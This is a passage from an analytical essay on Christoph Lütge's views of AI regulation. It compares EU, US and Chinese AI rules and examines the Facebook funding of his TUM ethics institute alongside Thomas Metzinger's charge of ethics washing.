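*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), a position paper, argues that the Act can also benefit companies commercially by giving them legal certainty and increasing consumers' trust. It presents the law as an answer to the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control early on, when nobody knows its effects, and hard to change once they are known. Sandboxes and tests under real conditions are meant to let the authorities act early and still learn as they go.

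Corina Apachițe of the car supplier AUMOVIO also saw a benefit for business, saying in Plattform Lernende Systeme's *AI Act* that the law had created a clear framework for the use of AI. However, much of the regulation in her industry comes from sector legislation. A small maker of medical software may find the same framework far less clear.

Lütge's comments on the GDPR show that he accepts the argument about trust in principle. But a law creates certainty only if companies know what it requires and when. Only days before the original deadline, the Digital Omnibus gave companies more time to prepare. Those that had prepared on time had already spent money that competitors betting on a delay had saved. A rule that rewards waiting would be objectionable under order ethics, although Lütge has not publicly criticised the Omnibus on these grounds.

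Lütge asks whether a particular rule does more good than harm. Some defenders of regulation make broader claims than the evidence supports. Jeannie Paterson, a founding co-director of the centre that hosted Lütge in Melbourne, said that "regulation does not hinder innovation", according to Tsinghua University's *International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum 2025* (2025). Some rules clearly hinder some innovations, and the Act's bans are meant to. At the same forum, Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore came closer to Lütge's position when he compared good governance to seat-belt laws, which make high speeds safer.

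### Rules in the US and China

In the interviews, Lütge mentions the US and China mostly as competitors and says little about their laws. He never claims they have no rules, but the competition argument is strongest if their companies can develop and sell AI with few restrictions. As of December 2026, that description is closer to the truth for the US than for China.

The US still has no federal counterpart to the AI Act, but states have filled part of the gap. California, for example, passed a law in 2025 that requires developers of the most powerful models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. American companies must also follow general laws on discrimination and consumer protection. They have fewer AI-specific duties before a product launch than European law provides for, but they must deal with differences between state laws.

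China regulates AI more tightly than the usual picture of a three-way race suggests. Since 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow rules on content, and many must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. In a list of governance initiatives from October 2024, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) classed China's measures for labelling AI-generated content as binding, like the EU AI Act, and the White House's AI commitments as voluntary. The labelling rules took effect in September 2025.

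European critics of the Act may therefore be surprised that a company with a general chatbot faces harder requirements in China than in the EU. In the EU, it must tell users that they are talking to a machine and mark the output as artificial. In China, it may need official approval before launch and must keep the chatbot from producing politically forbidden content. The comparison would be different for recruiting software, which the EU plans to regulate in much more detail.

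China combines these controls with strong state support for AI. Gong Ke, a speaker at the 2025 forum, described the government's "AI+ Action Plan" of August 2025, which aims for widespread use of intelligent applications by 2027. A country can evidently promote AI and regulate it at the same time. Chinese law is still not a model for Europe, because it also protects the state's control over information. In 2022, Lütge mentioned the moderation of online debates in China and asked how to handle such problems "from a democratic and pluralist perspective".

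He has nevertheless argued for working across borders. When he joined the advisory bodies of institutes in China and India, the IEAI quoted him as saying that it was no longer responsible to work only at a local, national or regional level. The ISDP (2026), in an interview with Tom Abram on Chinese AI policy, identifies technical safety and content labelling as areas where the EU and China might agree, but sees deeper disagreement over the authority of the state. On those terms, they could conceivably agree on how to mark a synthetic video, but would find it much harder to agree on how the police may use facial recognition.

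## Do Facebook's funding and the charge of ethics washing weaken his case?

In 2019, Lütge recommended ethical guidelines before new laws. His institute had just received its founding money from Facebook, a company that strict AI rules would constrain, and critics saw a conflict of interest. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger accused industry of using the debate about AI ethics to hold off regulation.

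### The gift and the contract

Facebook announced the gift in January 2019. In *Facebook and the Technical University of Munich Announce New Independent TUM Institute*, Quiñonero Candela (2019), a director at the company, described it as initial funding of $7.5 million over five years. TUM said the support came "without further specifications". Lütge expected it to pay for 10 to 15 people as a first step.

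The university and Facebook kept the contract confidential, but the Süddeutsche Zeitung, a Munich newspaper, reported some of its terms. Facebook could stop paying at any time after the first instalment. The contract also named Lütge as head of the institute and required Facebook's approval for anyone else to hold the post.

Facebook can't dictate a result under either term, but its right to stop paying makes every later payment depend on its goodwill. If Facebook paid in five equal instalments, for instance, stopping after the first would cost the institute $6 million. Staff who know this may avoid topics that could annoy the company, without anyone asking them to.

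They would have had a precedent in mind. In 2017 a Google-funded think tank in Washington pushed out a team of researchers after a senior member praised the EU's decision to fine Google. The praise had allegedly angered Google's leadership. Williams (2019) recalled the case in *Will a £6m Facebook grant compromise the independence of a pioneering new AI ethics institute?* when the Munich gift became public.

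Politicians in Berlin and Munich asked about the agreement and learned little. In February 2019 the federal government replied that it had no details and that outside funding does not call academic independence into question, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence an der TU München* (2019). The Bavarian science ministry did not have the text of the contract either, but it told a Green member of the state parliament that any influence by Facebook was out of the question, according to the Bayerischer Landtag's *Anfragen zum Plenum zur Plenarsitzung am 16./17./18. Juli 2019* (2019). The ministry was passing on what TUM had told it, so its assurance is no stronger than the university's own.

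### What Lütge's defence covers

Lütge gave his fullest defence in a Communications of the ACM interview that the IEAI dates to 10 November 2019. He described the money as a research gift without obligations, "not even reporting obligations". The interviewer pointed out that Facebook had promised to offer "an industry perspective on academic research proposals". Lütge answered that the company would not comment directly on the proposals or their selection. An independent advisory board had members from academia, industry and civil society but none from Facebook. He was also looking for other funders, and said Facebook encouraged this.

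If this is accurate, it answers the worry that Facebook picks the projects or edits the findings. It does not address Facebook's right to stop paying or its say over who runs the institute. The interviewer did not ask about those terms, which the Süddeutsche Zeitung seems to have reported only after the interview. Still, Facebook's say over the director is hard to reconcile with "no obligations whatsoever", because a university that needs a donor's approval to replace a director has an obligation to that donor, even if the director is free to research whatever he likes.

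Earlier that year, Lütge had also argued that the institute would be under less pressure to win a second grant because the first would pay for doctoral and postdoctoral researchers on temporary contracts, not for permanent professorships (Times Higher Education, *Facebook-funded AI ethics institute faces independence questions*, 2019). That is a reasonable answer for the end of the five years. It is weaker if Facebook can leave after the first year, because temporary staff would then have the most to lose.

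Lütge's own theory implies that the remedy is to change the incentives. For the institute, that would mean a payment that Facebook cannot revoke and a contract that anyone can read, though Lütge has not made this argument himself. Magnus Rattray, who directed the University of Manchester's Data Science Institute, preferred a more thorough solution, in which technology companies pay tax and governments fund such centres.

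Money from other funders would also have reduced the institute's dependence on Facebook. Facebook's five-year funding, counted from January 2019, would have ended in early 2024. There is no known public account of how much the company paid in total or who funds the institute now. A list of donors with dates and amounts would show whether Facebook is still a significant funder.

### Metzinger's charge and the EU guidelines

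Metzinger, a professor of theoretical philosophy in Mainz, was one of 52 experts whom the European Commission asked to write ethics guidelines for AI. The guidelines, which the Commission presented on 8 April 2019, are voluntary for companies. Their principles are respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. The group derived seven requirements from these principles, including safety, transparency and non-discrimination.

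Lütge was not in the group, but he had some stake in its work. He told Communications of the ACM that AI4People was a predecessor, and that the experts had adopted its five principles. (The final guidelines list four, since doing good is no longer a principle of its own.)

The main dispute inside the group concerned "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out. Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had the task of defining them. Klöver and Fanta's *No red lines* describes how industry members then pushed to delete the term, and how the final text referred to "tensions" and trade-offs instead. According to EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022), Metzinger said the industry members had threatened to leave if the document called anything non-negotiable. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, also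 a member, said that the head of the lobby group Digitaleurope had made sure the red lines were removed. Companies and their associations supplied 26 of the 52 experts, and only four of the 52 were specialists in ethics.

In slides for a European Parliament panel that March, Metzinger (2019) had already defined ethics washing as organising ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation. He demanded rules that are binding, enforceable and democratically legitimate. The next month he applied the term to the guidelines themselves in a newspaper article, writing that industry cultivates such debates "to buy time" (quoted in Haggstrom, 2019, *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*). Even so, his *Ethics washing made in Europe* called the guidelines the best in the world on the subject.

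He was harsher about Munich. In Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation* (2019), he said that TUM had done "great damage to its reputation" by taking Facebook's money and that nobody believed the company was sincere. Klöver and Fanta also counted the new institute as a case of ethics washing.

On 12 April 2019, the Tagesspiegel published Lütge's article "Über Ethik-Waschmaschinen und andere Fabelwesen" (roughly, "On ethics washing machines and other mythical creatures"). The title plays on the German title of Metzinger's earlier piece, "Ethik-Waschmaschinen made in Europe".

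Six days later, in the second Times Higher Education article, Lütge replied that even if one doubts a company's motives, "what counts for ethics is the outcome". He had made this argument more fully in February, saying he saw nothing unethical in Facebook gaining in reputation if the research makes algorithms fairer and safer for many people. He admitted that companies sometimes fund academic guidance to avoid regulation, but argued that Facebook had made clear it would accept government oversight. He also warned that the company could not hand over the money and then ignore the findings.

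Lütge's reply applies order ethics, which gives little weight to motives, to a donation. It is a good answer to the complaint that Facebook is insincere. But if he judges the gift by its outcomes, he must also count any delay it causes to legislation. If the institute's research made one company's hiring software somewhat fairer, but the goodwill it created delayed for two years a law that would have made all such software fairer, Lütge's own test might count against the gift. Whether anything like this happened is a factual question that his reply does not settle.

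### Did the money change his views?

There is no known evidence that Facebook's funding shaped Lütge's views. He had worked out his theory years before the 2019 grant, and his work on rules for self-driving cars also predated it. During the five years of the grant he became more open to regulation, moving from caution to co-writing proposals for applying the draft AI Act, some of which pointed towards more oversight.

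However, a funder doesn't need to change anyone's mind if it can choose whom to fund. Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Toronto told EUobserver that money does not necessarily alter a scholar's opinion, but that academics critical of large technology companies are less likely to apply for posts those companies pay for. In his view, friendlier opinions then become too common in research and policymaking, even though everyone involved is sincere. The clause about who heads the institute fits this pattern, because it secured the job for a scholar whose views Facebook could look up in advance. An equally able critic of the company did not get the same staff and publicity.

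Facebook's successor Meta told EUobserver that it does not tie its contributions to "specific positions or research outcome". That may well be true, but a company can choose to fund researchers whose views already suit it without setting any such condition.

Showing that Lütge is biased would take evidence such as a project that the institute dropped under pressure, or a habit of treating Facebook more gently than its competitors. A single favourable remark isn't enough. When Communications of the ACM asked him whether Facebook is a media company, which would have given it heavier legal responsibilities, he found the question difficult but said Facebook was not one in the traditional sense, because such companies produce their own content. This suited Facebook, but in the same answer he said that platforms are responsible for having rules on content, and plenty of people who never received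 money from Facebook would agree with him on both points.

The soundness of his arguments does not depend on Facebook's funding or the charge of ethics washing. The calculation with the two software firms gives the same result whoever funds him. His warning that strict rules could leave Europe behind has support even from Metzinger, who in Forschung & Lehre's *Geist aus der Flasche* (2021) called it a good argument that high ethical standards would drive innovative research to countries with low ones. Metzinger did not, however, think Europe should give up its standards for that reason.

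The funding matters more where Lütge asks readers to take his word for something. In April 2019 he said that Facebook "has really understood that it needs to change its approach". He was judging the intentions of a donor whose money he receives, so readers have reason to discount what he said. They have the same reason to discount his statement that the company accepted oversight, and its later conduct is at best mixed evidence for that claim. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code went far beyond the Act. The code is voluntary, so Meta was not refusing to obey the law, but its decision hardly suggests that it welcomes detailed supervision.

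### What the AI Act does to both positions

The Commission proposed a binding law two years after publishing the guidelines. Metzinger's strongest claim, that ethical debate serves as a substitute for law, therefore did not hold for the EU as a whole. The Act even covers several of the uses that he and Bergmann had wanted to exclude.

| Red line proposed for the guidelines | Treatment in the EU AI Act |
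|---|---|
| Research on autonomous weapons | Military AI falls outside the Act |
| Scoring of citizens | Ban on social scoring |
| Automatic identification by facial recognition | Ban on real-time use by police in public spaces, with exceptions |
| AI systems that operate in disguise | Duty to disclose, but no general ban |

The guidelines also influenced the law. EUobserver reports that the Commission used five of their seven requirements in its 2021 draft but considered environmental and social well-being too vague for a legal act.

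The weaker claim, that the debate caused delay, is harder to dismiss. The expert group had to write the guidelines and also recommend how the EU should regulate AI. Klöver and Fanta report that the group broke off its discussion of laws in November 2018 because it feared it would not finish the guidelines in time, and that this work was still on hold the following April. So the guidelines held up the legal recommendations for about five months, though nobody can say whether the Act would otherwise have come that much sooner.

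Metzinger's complaints became more specific once legislation was expected. In *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, he and the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh assessed the Commission's policy paper of February 2020. They thought its strongest proposal was to check AI systems before sale, but they objected that the checks would cover only high-risk sectors, because companies could then introduce anything not clearly labelled high-risk. Lütge and his co-authors also objected to how the later draft law sorted risks, so by 2022 both men were criticising details of a law whose basic purpose they accepted.

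Metzinger remained critical of industry after the 2021 draft. He told Forschung & Lehre that the draft ignored his proposal for a professorship in AI ethics at every European university and dealt with autonomous weapons in a single sentence, which he attributed to the arms lobby. He also said that large companies wanted only voluntary commitments and staged pseudo-debates to gain time. He may be right about what the companies wanted, but they had not got it, because binding rules had already been drafted.

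Lütge can point out that events followed roughly the order he recommended, guidelines first and then a law. His remark that digital markets were still changing also proved correct. The 2021 draft had no separate rules for general-purpose models, and lawmakers had to add them during the negotiations. But they could do so fairly quickly because a draft already existed. The market still has not settled, so waiting for that would have delayed the law further.

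Order ethics implies, however, that guidelines can prepare for a law but cannot replace one where good conduct is expensive. In 2019 Lütge did not say how long this preparation should last or what should end it. Metzinger's charge is strongest here, because a company that never wants a law and a scholar who wants a better one later will both ask for guidelines in the meantime.
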